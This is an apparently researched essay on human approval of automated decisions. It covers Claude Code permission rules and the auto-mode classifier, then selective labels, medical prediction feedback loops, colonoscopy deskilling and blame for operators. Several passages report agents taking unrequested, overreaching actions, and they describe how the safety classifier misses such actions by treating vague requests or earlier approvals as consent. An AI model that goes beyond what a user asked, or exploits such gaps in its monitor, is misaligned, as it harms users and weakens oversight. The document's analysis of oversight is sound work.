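Claude Code users can write allow rules, which are standing permissions for any command that fits a pattern. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is much the same. If those are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

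These rules are usually much wider than the approvals that led to them. A developer may correctly approve the same Python test script forty times, then write a rule that also covers scripts that don't exist yet, including any that would delete her files.

Forty approvals may not even show that she was content with the first forty runs. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found the requests all similar and "stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as sufficient evidence that a user wants the same decision made for her in future. Some of the trust may be earned, since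 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, but a log of clicks would look the same whether the user trusted the agent or had stopped caring.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily produce better decisions than answering prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval or review by a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them, and then approved most of the overreaching actions.

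*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers on how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities of varying risk, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Most of the rest could reflect individual developers treating particular activities differently, or measurement error. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The developers were volunteers reporting their own behavior.

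### Companies that stopped asking

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a filter that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built before Claude Code offered one. The filter sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. The engineer dropped the project when Anthropic released its own automated check, called *auto mode*. Organisations can set such permissions for all their staff. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

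People at these companies kept some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer still approves each action when the agent reviews a colleague's work in his name. Garner's platform manager doesn't let the agent send messages or emails without asking. At Gusto, a third company, an engineer goes back to checking each action when he works on live infrastructure. All three exceptions depend on what a mistake could do to other people or to running systems, and an approval rate could not have identified any of them.

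Vorwerck wrote these accounts for Anthropic, which chose satisfied customers. The only safety figure is that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included an action the classifier blocked. The company takes this as evidence that the check works without getting in the way. But like a count of overrides, this figure doesn't show how many blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous actions the classifier allowed.

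### From an option to a default

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts in March 2026. That month, Anthropic released auto mode as a trial for Team plan customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve it first. By August, users were accepting 97% of prompts. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed optional for large companies and for people who use Claude through a cloud provider. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) explained that this was to let administrators evaluate it.

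On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In Claude Code, the default has since stopped varying by plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that from version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code editor sessions start in auto mode unless a setting changes this. The new default was in place by 23 November, when *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) advised teams to check whether an update had loosened their oversight without anyone deciding it should. A few actions still need a person's approval by default, such as deleting critical system folders or using a tool the organisation has marked "ask".

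Between March and August, the share of prompts that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have read the prompts less carefully. The spread of allow rules should have raised the share, because when routine commands no longer cause a prompt, a larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve rejection. But the mix of users changed too, and cautious people may answer prompts differently from those who had moved to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the fall can't be attributed to any of these causes.

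Anthropic, unlike the benefits office's managers, took the high approval rate as a sign of inattention, which led it to test the alternative.

The August change also affected different people from those auto mode was first meant for. In March, Anthropic recommended the mode to users who had switched off all checks, for whom any check is an improvement, and to those for whom approving every step wasn't worth the small gain in safety. But users who had chosen a different default, such as running without checks, kept it after 14 August or at most were asked whether to switch. The new default automatically moved those who had never changed the setting, which until then had been to ask for approval. Some of them were surely clicking without reading, but others were careful reviewers, for whom Anthropic had called auto mode arguably a step backwards.

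### How good the replacement is

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files and edit those inside the project without review, since a developer can inspect and undo such edits later. Other actions go to a fast filter that is tuned to block uncertain cases. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about it before deciding whether to allow it.

The second stage spares users many needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

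Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include overreaching actions that nobody noticed. The rates at which the classifier and human reviewers miss such actions are unknown.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Sometimes the user had only asked for something vaguely related, such as tidying up a piece of work. Sometimes she had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier counted that as permission for the new one. Here the feedback loop operates within a single session, without retraining. A user clicks "yes" without reading, and a few minutes later that approval helps a more dangerous action get through. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no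 change that did more good than harm.

The best argument for delegating anyway is that the classifier caught far more of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment than the testers did. Even a 30% miss rate would be far lower than the testers' 86%, although the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the 52 real ones may have been harder to judge.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because it covers only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Among these, serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%), and Anthropic says the difference held at every level of severity it tested. If the pipeline flags both kinds of session equally often, auto mode's advantage is real. But suppose, for illustration, that it flags one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions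 of each kind, it would flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions, of which about six and seven would contain serious harm, so the advantage would disappear. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often it flags each kind.

All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the product. Still, the case for replacing a human approver with the classifier is fairly strong when the person approves out of habit, but weak when they are attentive. Anthropic itself recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

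### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users were delegating more to Claude Code long before the default changed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.)

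Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, a user can stay in control without approving anything in advance, and a rule requiring approval of every action would inconvenience users without making anyone safer.

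The figures also fit a less comforting interpretation, in which users got tired of prompts, switched them off, and now interrupt mainly because no prompt gives them a chance to object. As The Decoder pointed out, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action is not on the list, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done, so they don't show how well these users would catch a harmful command.

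We also can't be sure that experience changed anyone. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to average about five a day. People who use a programming agent that heavily may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some of the rise came from people finding the setting they would have chosen on the first day.

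Surveys also leave it unclear how closely people monitor agents. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 40.2% said they let them run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and some must have, so the same developer may monitor agents closely at some times and very little at others.

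### Whether the tasks get bigger

If an agent no longer stops for approval, its user can give it longer jobs, including some that would hardly be possible otherwise. The Nuro engineer started an agent at ten in the evening, and it worked until five in the morning, leaving him three finished changes to review. If it had needed approval for a command at 10.15, it would have waited all night.

It is much harder to show that delegation has made tasks grow in general. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

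Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation for longer turns, because turn length rose smoothly and did not jump when it released a new model. That seems reasonable, but it leaves several other explanations. Users may have become more ambitious, the software around the model improved, and a different mix of people was using it. A longer turn also isn't necessarily a bigger task, since a slower agent takes longer to do the same work.

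*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to estimate what the work in each of some 400,000 sessions would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average session's estimated value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, with increases of 43% for building new software and 32% for fixing broken software. The share of sessions spent on fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while running software, analysing data and writing documents took up more. Anthropic describes the prices as coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

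People were therefore giving the agent more valuable work while many of them were approving less of it. An improving model would produce both trends, so neither need have caused the other. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct.

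The dates are an even bigger obstacle. The turn-length figures stop before auto mode existed, and the task values stop in April, a few weeks after its first release and four months before it became the default, so neither can show any effect of that change. In later figures from Anthropic, auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, and the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. But people who adopt a new mode early are often already the most productive, and removing permission prompts will lengthen the time between interruptions even if the tasks stay the same.

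Anthropic could get closer to an answer by comparing plans, because the default changed on some in August and on others later. If Pro and Team users' tasks grew after 14 August but Enterprise users' tasks did not, delegation would be a likely cause. Switching a random half of users first would have given better evidence.

Anthropic estimates that when developers built their own agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The company thinks both figures are too high because its classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Despite the faults of its rule, the benefits office began by delegating its simple claims, but with agents, people are less involved in the complex work, partly because nobody can approve each of several hundred steps.

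### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Software work is unusually easy to delegate because developers can test code and undo changes. In medicine, it can take a specialist to tell whether an output is right. Even so, a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes the final report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It does this only for images it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest.

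The most useful published evidence came a year later, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). Plesner and colleagues ran the software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The images dated from January 2020, so no report from the software had influenced the patients' care. Three chest radiologists had judged each image for the study, and the researchers could calculate an error rate directly from these independent labels.

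The radiologists found something abnormal in 1,100 of the images. The software declined to call 1,090 of these normal, or 99.1%. Among the 617 images with critical findings, it missed one. The hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of abnormal cases and had recognised 93.5% of the critical ones, so the comparison with ordinary practice favours the software. (A busy radiologist may leave a harmless finding out of a report on purpose, which explains part of the difference.)

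The system could take over only the 120 of 429 normal images that it recognised as normal. These came from 7.8% of all the patients, so a hospital that used it this way would still need a radiologist to read the rest.

The 99.1% can also make the software look better than it is. The software would have signed off 130 images, 120 normal and ten that it got wrong, so about one in 13 of its unsupervised reports would have missed something, usually nothing critical. The benefits office should calculate the same figure, because the error rate that matters after delegation is the one among cases that nobody checks any more.

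This study didn't measure what happened to patients after a hospital stopped reading these images, and its result comes from four hospitals in one month. But it shows that an organisation can get the evidence for delegation before it delegates, without using any approvals as evidence.

### What a sound rule would require

The benefits office could do the same by having clerks decide 1,000 randomly chosen simple claims from the file without seeing the system's proposals, then recheck every claim on which they and the system disagree. At ten minutes each, the first decisions would take about 167 hours. If the system turned out to be wrong on 20 of the claims, the office could be 95% confident that its error rate on simple claims was below about 3%. For complex claims, a sample of 100 would be enough to reject delegation, because it would contain around 22 errors. Neither result depends on the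 operators' catch rate, so less careful review wouldn't make the system look more accurate.

The result would apply only to claims like those in the sample. A rule should therefore delegate only the kinds of cases the evidence covers, and an allow rule for anything written in Python is too broad. A rule could also delegate just one kind of decision, like ChestLink's permission to report only normal images. The office might let the system pay simple claims on its own but keep a person involved in every refusal, if it would rather lose some money than leave a claimant with none.

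Sampling cannot show whether a 2% error rate is acceptable. If the office stops reviewing simple claims, it saves the operators' time but makes 160 wrong decisions a year on those claims instead of 136. Someone has to decide whether the time saved justifies the extra errors, and the rule should name that person, who would then have a reason to ask where the error rate came from. Under the 98% rule, review of the complex claims ends when a number in a spreadsheet passes a threshold, without anyone making that decision. Claude Code moved in a similar direction. In March, an administrator had to switch on auto mode before a team could use it, but after August teams got it even if their administrator did nothing.

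The permission should also expire. The sample covers one version of the system and one year's claims, and both will change. Anthropic measured its 17% on a classifier it has since revised, and according to Ganglani, new versions of Claude Code come out almost daily. Some programming tools already let users grant a permission for a single session. The office's permission might last a year, or less if the developers retrain the model or the law changes. When it expired, operators would go back to reviewing simple claims unless the named person had a new sample and signed again. An expiry date works only if the office still has clerks who can decide a claim from the file.

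## What is no longer learned when people stop deciding

To judge whether the system should keep its permission, the benefits office needs claims that people decided independently and clerks who can still decide them. The longer clerks only approve the system's decisions, the fewer of both it has. When a decision affects what happens next, the office's records can't show what would have happened if a clerk had decided differently.

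### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the record contains outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. Judges have the same problem with bail, because they never learn what a defendant jailed until trial would have done if released.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained only on approved cases estimates something different from what its users want to know. A lender, for example, wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay. Its records cover only applicants whom someone already considered a good risk, so the model learns how likely those people are to repay and has to extrapolate to everyone else.

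Statisticians often correct for gaps like this by giving more weight to cases that are rare in the data. If the lender accepts one in four applicants of a certain kind, each accepted applicant counts four times. This method doesn't work if the lender accepts none of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such complete gaps are to be expected, because the cases people find easiest to refuse never produce an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

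Habitual approval probably widens the gaps in a lender's repayment data. Loan officers who decide for themselves disagree with one another, so an applicant whom most of them would refuse sometimes gets a loan. A system applies the same cut-off to everyone, and if officers approve all its refusals, the lender has no repayment records for applicants below that cut-off.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using human judgement to fill in missing outcomes. Where experts almost always refuse, developers assume the experts are right and add those cases to the training data as if the outcome were known. The researchers tested this on records of calls about 47,305 children to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years, which was recorded only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation. The method made almost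 no difference on the real data because there were few kinds of case that call workers consistently screened out. In a partly artificial version with many such cases, a model trained only on observed outcomes misjudged them, and testing it on observed outcomes did not reveal the errors.

The method treats consistent decisions as evidence of expertise. If operators approve by habit, their decisions are consistent because the same system made them all. The developers would then be adding the system's own refusals to the training data as if they were expert knowledge.

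### Overrides as a source of data

Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025), in *Error in the Loop*, defend overrides on unusual grounds. They accept evidence that most human overrides of algorithms are mistakes, but argue that some of these mistakes are useful because they produce outcomes the algorithm would never have seen. For a lender, it works like this:

| System proposes | Operator | Does the lender learn whether the applicant repays? |
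|---|---|---|
| Loan | Approves | Yes |
| Loan | Overrides | No |
| Refusal | Approves | No |
| Refusal | Overrides | Yes |

Overriding a refusal adds a case to the training data, and overriding a grant removes one. Copus and colleagues simulated human overrides of refusals in data on parole, credit and law-school admissions. In all three, the overrides significantly improved the predictive value of the new data.

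Suppose a lender's model predicts that 30% of self-employed applicants will default, when the true figure is 10%, and the system proposes refusing them all. Loan officers override 25 of these refusals, and three of the borrowers default. If the model were right, the lender should expect seven or eight defaults, and would see three or fewer only about once in 30 times. The lender therefore has a reason to doubt its model, which it would not have had if the officers had approved every refusal.

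But the officers probably would not have picked those 25 applicants at random. If they chose the people who made the best impression, the low default rate may not apply to the rest. The overrides were also only simulated. In practice, an office where staff change fewer than 1% of the system's proposals, as they did in Polish job centres, would collect very little data this way.

Copus and colleagues propose allowing people to override refusals but not grants. They consider this politically feasible because the public demand for human oversight is strongest when an algorithm denies someone a benefit. The need for data is a much better reason to allow overrides of refusals than to forbid overrides of grants. If the lender grants 8,000 loans a year, it loses one outcome in 8,000 by cancelling a loan, whereas reversing a refusal gives it an outcome of a kind it otherwise lacks. It could allow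 both kinds of override and lose little data, unless its officers mostly cancelled loans close to the cut-off, where outcomes are also scarce.

The ban on overriding grants also shifts harm onto other people. A prisoner wrongly refused parole knows about the decision and can contest it, but the future victim of a prisoner wrongly released usually doesn't know there was a decision to contest. An official who found a recent threat in the file that the model had not taken into account would have no power to stop the release. A wrongful grant can also hurt the recipient, such as a borrower left with a debt she can't repay.

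Copus and colleagues can reasonably point to evidence that most overrides are mistakes. If officials who block releases are usually wrong, the ban would prevent more needless detentions than it would cause dangerous releases. But the two errors may do very unequal harm, and an average over all overrides doesn't settle what to do when an official has information the model lacked. Spain's VioGén had the opposite restriction. Officers could raise a woman's risk score but not lower it, which protected possible victims but created some unnecessary police work. The choice between these restrictions depends on who should bear the errors, and the amount of training data can't settle that.

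The proposal also doesn't fit every kind of decision. In the benefits office, appeals test refusals but not payments, so when an operator changes a refusal to a payment, the office may learn less about that claim.

### Nine per cent, then zero

Sometimes the record contains an outcome for every case, but the decision has changed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO is expensive and risky, the hospital in the example does not offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%.

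A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital follows a rule that withholds ECMO from such patients, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these records, it predicts 0%. The prediction was self-fulfilling, like a terminal prognosis that leads doctors to choose palliative care.

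Balcarcel and colleagues don't say how many of the earlier patients had received the treatment, but it matters a great deal. Suppose there were 100, of whom 50 received ECMO and nine of those survived, while all 50 without it died. Average survival was 9%, but survival with treatment was 18%, well above the hospital's limit. The model had mixed treated and untreated patients and produced a figure that applied to neither group. (If doctors had chosen the fittest patients for ECMO, 18% would be too optimistic for the others.)

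After the rule takes effect, the hospital can't discover this mistake from its new records, because no such patient receives the treatment. It would also miss any improvement in the treatment. If better machines raised survival with ECMO to 30%, the retrained model would still predict 0%. A few doctors could supply the missing evidence by overriding the rule, but only if the hospital let them and they still considered each patient individually.

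Balcarcel and colleagues suggest training models to predict what would happen under a specific treatment. This addresses the mistake directly, but it requires either data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Once a hospital has stopped treating a group altogether, its new records can't be used to estimate the effect of treatment on that group.

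The example is invented, but doctors do use predictions in this way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) cites small-cell lung cancer, where some prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### When harm makes a model look better

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a hospital's accuracy statistics may not show that using a model is harming patients. In their main example, a clinic has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with a good outlook. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy,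 so the clinic withdraws the treatment from the people it was helping.

The following numbers are invented to show the effect. There are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group and raises survival in the second from 20% to 40%.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
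| Clinic follows the model | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Following the model means that 20 people lose their six months. It also raises the AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks patients, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart and so easier to distinguish.

The proof applies to a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature, with an unchanged mix of patients. Doctors treated everyone before the model was introduced, and afterwards they treat only the group with the better predicted survival. If the treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, and neither group's outcome is certain, the AUC stays the same or rises. The model does harm if the group that loses the treatment had benefited from it. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on old data.

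The AUC can also fall because doctors have started treating high-risk patients and prevented some deaths, so a hospital can't interpret a change in the AUC without knowing which patients it treated before.

*Calibration*, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the event occurs, is more informative here. The clinic's model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and the clinic now sees 20%, so something has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has not affected outcomes. But a model retrained on the clinic's recent records would predict 20% and match the outcomes, so its calibration would not show that these patients used to do better.

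These results cover only a very simple model, deployed once and not retrained. In the researchers' simulations, harmful models also became more accurate when the treatment helped some patients and hurt others, and their AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. No one knows how often this happens in hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model harms patients by randomly giving it to some caregivers and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. This test is much harder to run once every caregiver uses the model.

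### Colonoscopies with the software switched off

The people who review a system's decisions may also lose practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still does the examination, so the software takes over less of the work than a system whose decisions a person only approves.

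Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the appointment date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures under the new arrangement. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

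Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648) on days when they worked without it. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Nobody can tell from this comparison whether the software caused the fall. All the doctors received it, so there was no group working without it in the same months. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the records don't show, especially since the reason for the examination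 was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The results on days with the software are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, which was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in the patients would lower detection both with and without the software. A loss of skill that the software only partly offset would do the same, but that would mean doctors did no better with the software than they had before it was introduced. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck.

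Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. Budzyń and colleagues themselves called for randomised trials and later described their work as hypothesis-generating.

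The effect, if real, may reflect a change in attention rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when software was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for marks may search less actively when the software is off, although she still can. In a letter replying to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless if hospitals make sure doctors can still manage without the software. But such a shift should have some visible benefit, and detection with the software on was no higher than before its introduction.

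### A trial that found no loss

The results of a Norwegian trial are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

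| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial makes a large loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The Polish doctors were also still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software altogether, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly small growths that the Norwegian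 trial would not have counted.

The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may not have relied on it, in which case they had little skill to lose. Less experienced doctors did benefit, but their later detection rate of 36.3% was not significantly better than their starting rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors also gained about two years of experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without software.

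These studies don't establish that experts lose skill when software helps them, and they offer little evidence about people who merely approve its outputs. The doctors in both countries kept handling the camera and examining every patient, while a habitual approver in the benefits office might go years without deciding a claim from the file.

### Fewer cases and less practised reviewers

Suppose the benefits office delegates its simple claims to the system and reviews that permission three years later. Its newest independent decisions are three years old, and some predate changes in the law. It therefore asks clerks to decide 1,000 claims from the file and compares their answers with the system's. The system is wrong on 20 of them.

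Clerks who still do this work every day might be wrong on 1% of claims. They would disagree with the system about 30 times, and the system would be at fault in 20 of them. Clerks who are out of practice might be wrong on 10%. They would disagree about 116 times, and the system would be at fault in only 18. The office would then have almost four times as many disagreements to settle, and the people settling them would be out of practice too. These figures assume that each claim has only two possible decisions and that the clerks' mistakes are unrelated to the system's.

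A manager who saw that the clerks were wrong in five out of six disagreements with the system would probably conclude that they were worse than the system and that checking was a waste of time. She would be right about the clerks' current ability. But if delegation had caused their decline, it would also have produced the evidence for continuing to delegate. Clerks hired after the change would be at an even greater disadvantage, because they would never have learned to decide claims without the system.

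More independent cases can't fully compensate for unpractised reviewers, because a larger sample doesn't remove errors they make consistently. Even skilled reviewers can't recover outcomes that never occurred, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The loss of skill and the loss of outcomes also reinforce each other, because people need to see outcomes to improve their judgement, and a loan officer who approves every refusal never finds out which ones were mistakes.

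Regular work without the system would partly address both problems. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the software switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. If operators in the benefits office decided 500 claims a year from the file, they would get practice and produce independent labels. It is unclear whether that would be enough practice. The Polish doctors did almost half their colonoscopies without software, and if Budzyń and colleagues are right about the cause of their decline, that was not enough to prevent it.

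## Who is responsible when approval has become routine

After three years of approving the system's proposals, an operator in the benefits office can no longer decide a difficult claim unaided, but she still signs every decision. If one of those decisions leaves a claimant without money for rent, the claimant will want to know who is at fault. People ordinarily blame someone for approving something only if she knew what she was approving, could have refused, and had the time and means to check. All three conditions can weaken even if the operator's duties stay the same.

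### The same job description

Suppose her job description reads "reviews each proposed decision and approves it if it is correct". When the system is new, she receives 42 claims in a seven-hour day, which leaves ten minutes for each. Two years later, some of her colleagues have gone and she receives 210, which leaves two minutes for each. Checking a claim properly still takes ten minutes, so she can do it for at most one claim in five.

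Refusing has also become harder. If each rejection requires a 20-minute form, it used to take as long as reviewing two claims and now takes as long as reviewing ten. In other systems, reviewers never had full power to refuse. Spanish police officers, for example, could not lower a VioGén score.

She also knows less about what she approves. The developers have retrained the model twice, and nobody has explained to her why it now refuses some claims it used to pay. Delegation can reduce this knowledge further, because a standing permission covers actions that nobody has seen yet.

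An investigator who compared the job description with the wrong decisions would conclude that the operators had failed to do their work. The staffing figures suggest otherwise. The system makes 600 errors in 10,000 claims. If operators opened one file in five at random and always found the mistake, they would catch 120. They actually catch 90. More effort would therefore have prevented about 30 of the 510 wrong decisions, and the other 480 would have gone through anyway. (Operators who could tell which files looked suspicious might catch more than 120, so the split is only approximate.)

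### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a *moral crumple zone* as a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it, while the system and the people behind it escape blame. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was shut. The light showed only whether the plant had sent the signal to close the valve. Elish argues that the blame still fell on the operators.

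A later case shows how unevenly responsibility can be assigned. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one and rarely reviewed its safety drivers' behaviour. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

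She was not blameless, because she was supposed to watch the road and could have. Elish's idea fits the case because only she received criminal punishment, although the company had made inattention more likely and harder to detect.

An approver can protect an office before anyone tries to assign blame. When a claimant complains, the office can reply that an officer reviewed her case, and the complaint may end there.

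### Errors that nobody chose

Elish worries that the wrong person takes the blame, while Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), worries that nobody can fairly take it. He considers machines that keep learning after their makers release them, and argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only as far as they can predict and control it. If the machine has learned something that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, blaming either seems unfair, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

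Developers who retrain a model on approvals are responsible for the mistakes it learns, even if they didn't foresee the particular mistake. The benefits office's model may come to count more and more people's wages twice, although no developer wrote such a rule and the operators only approved single cases. But the developers chose to train on decisions that operators had made after seeing the model's output, and Adam and colleagues had described the danger by 2020. A restaurant owner who never cleans his kitchen is likewise responsible for the food poisoning, even if he couldn't have said which customer would fall ill.

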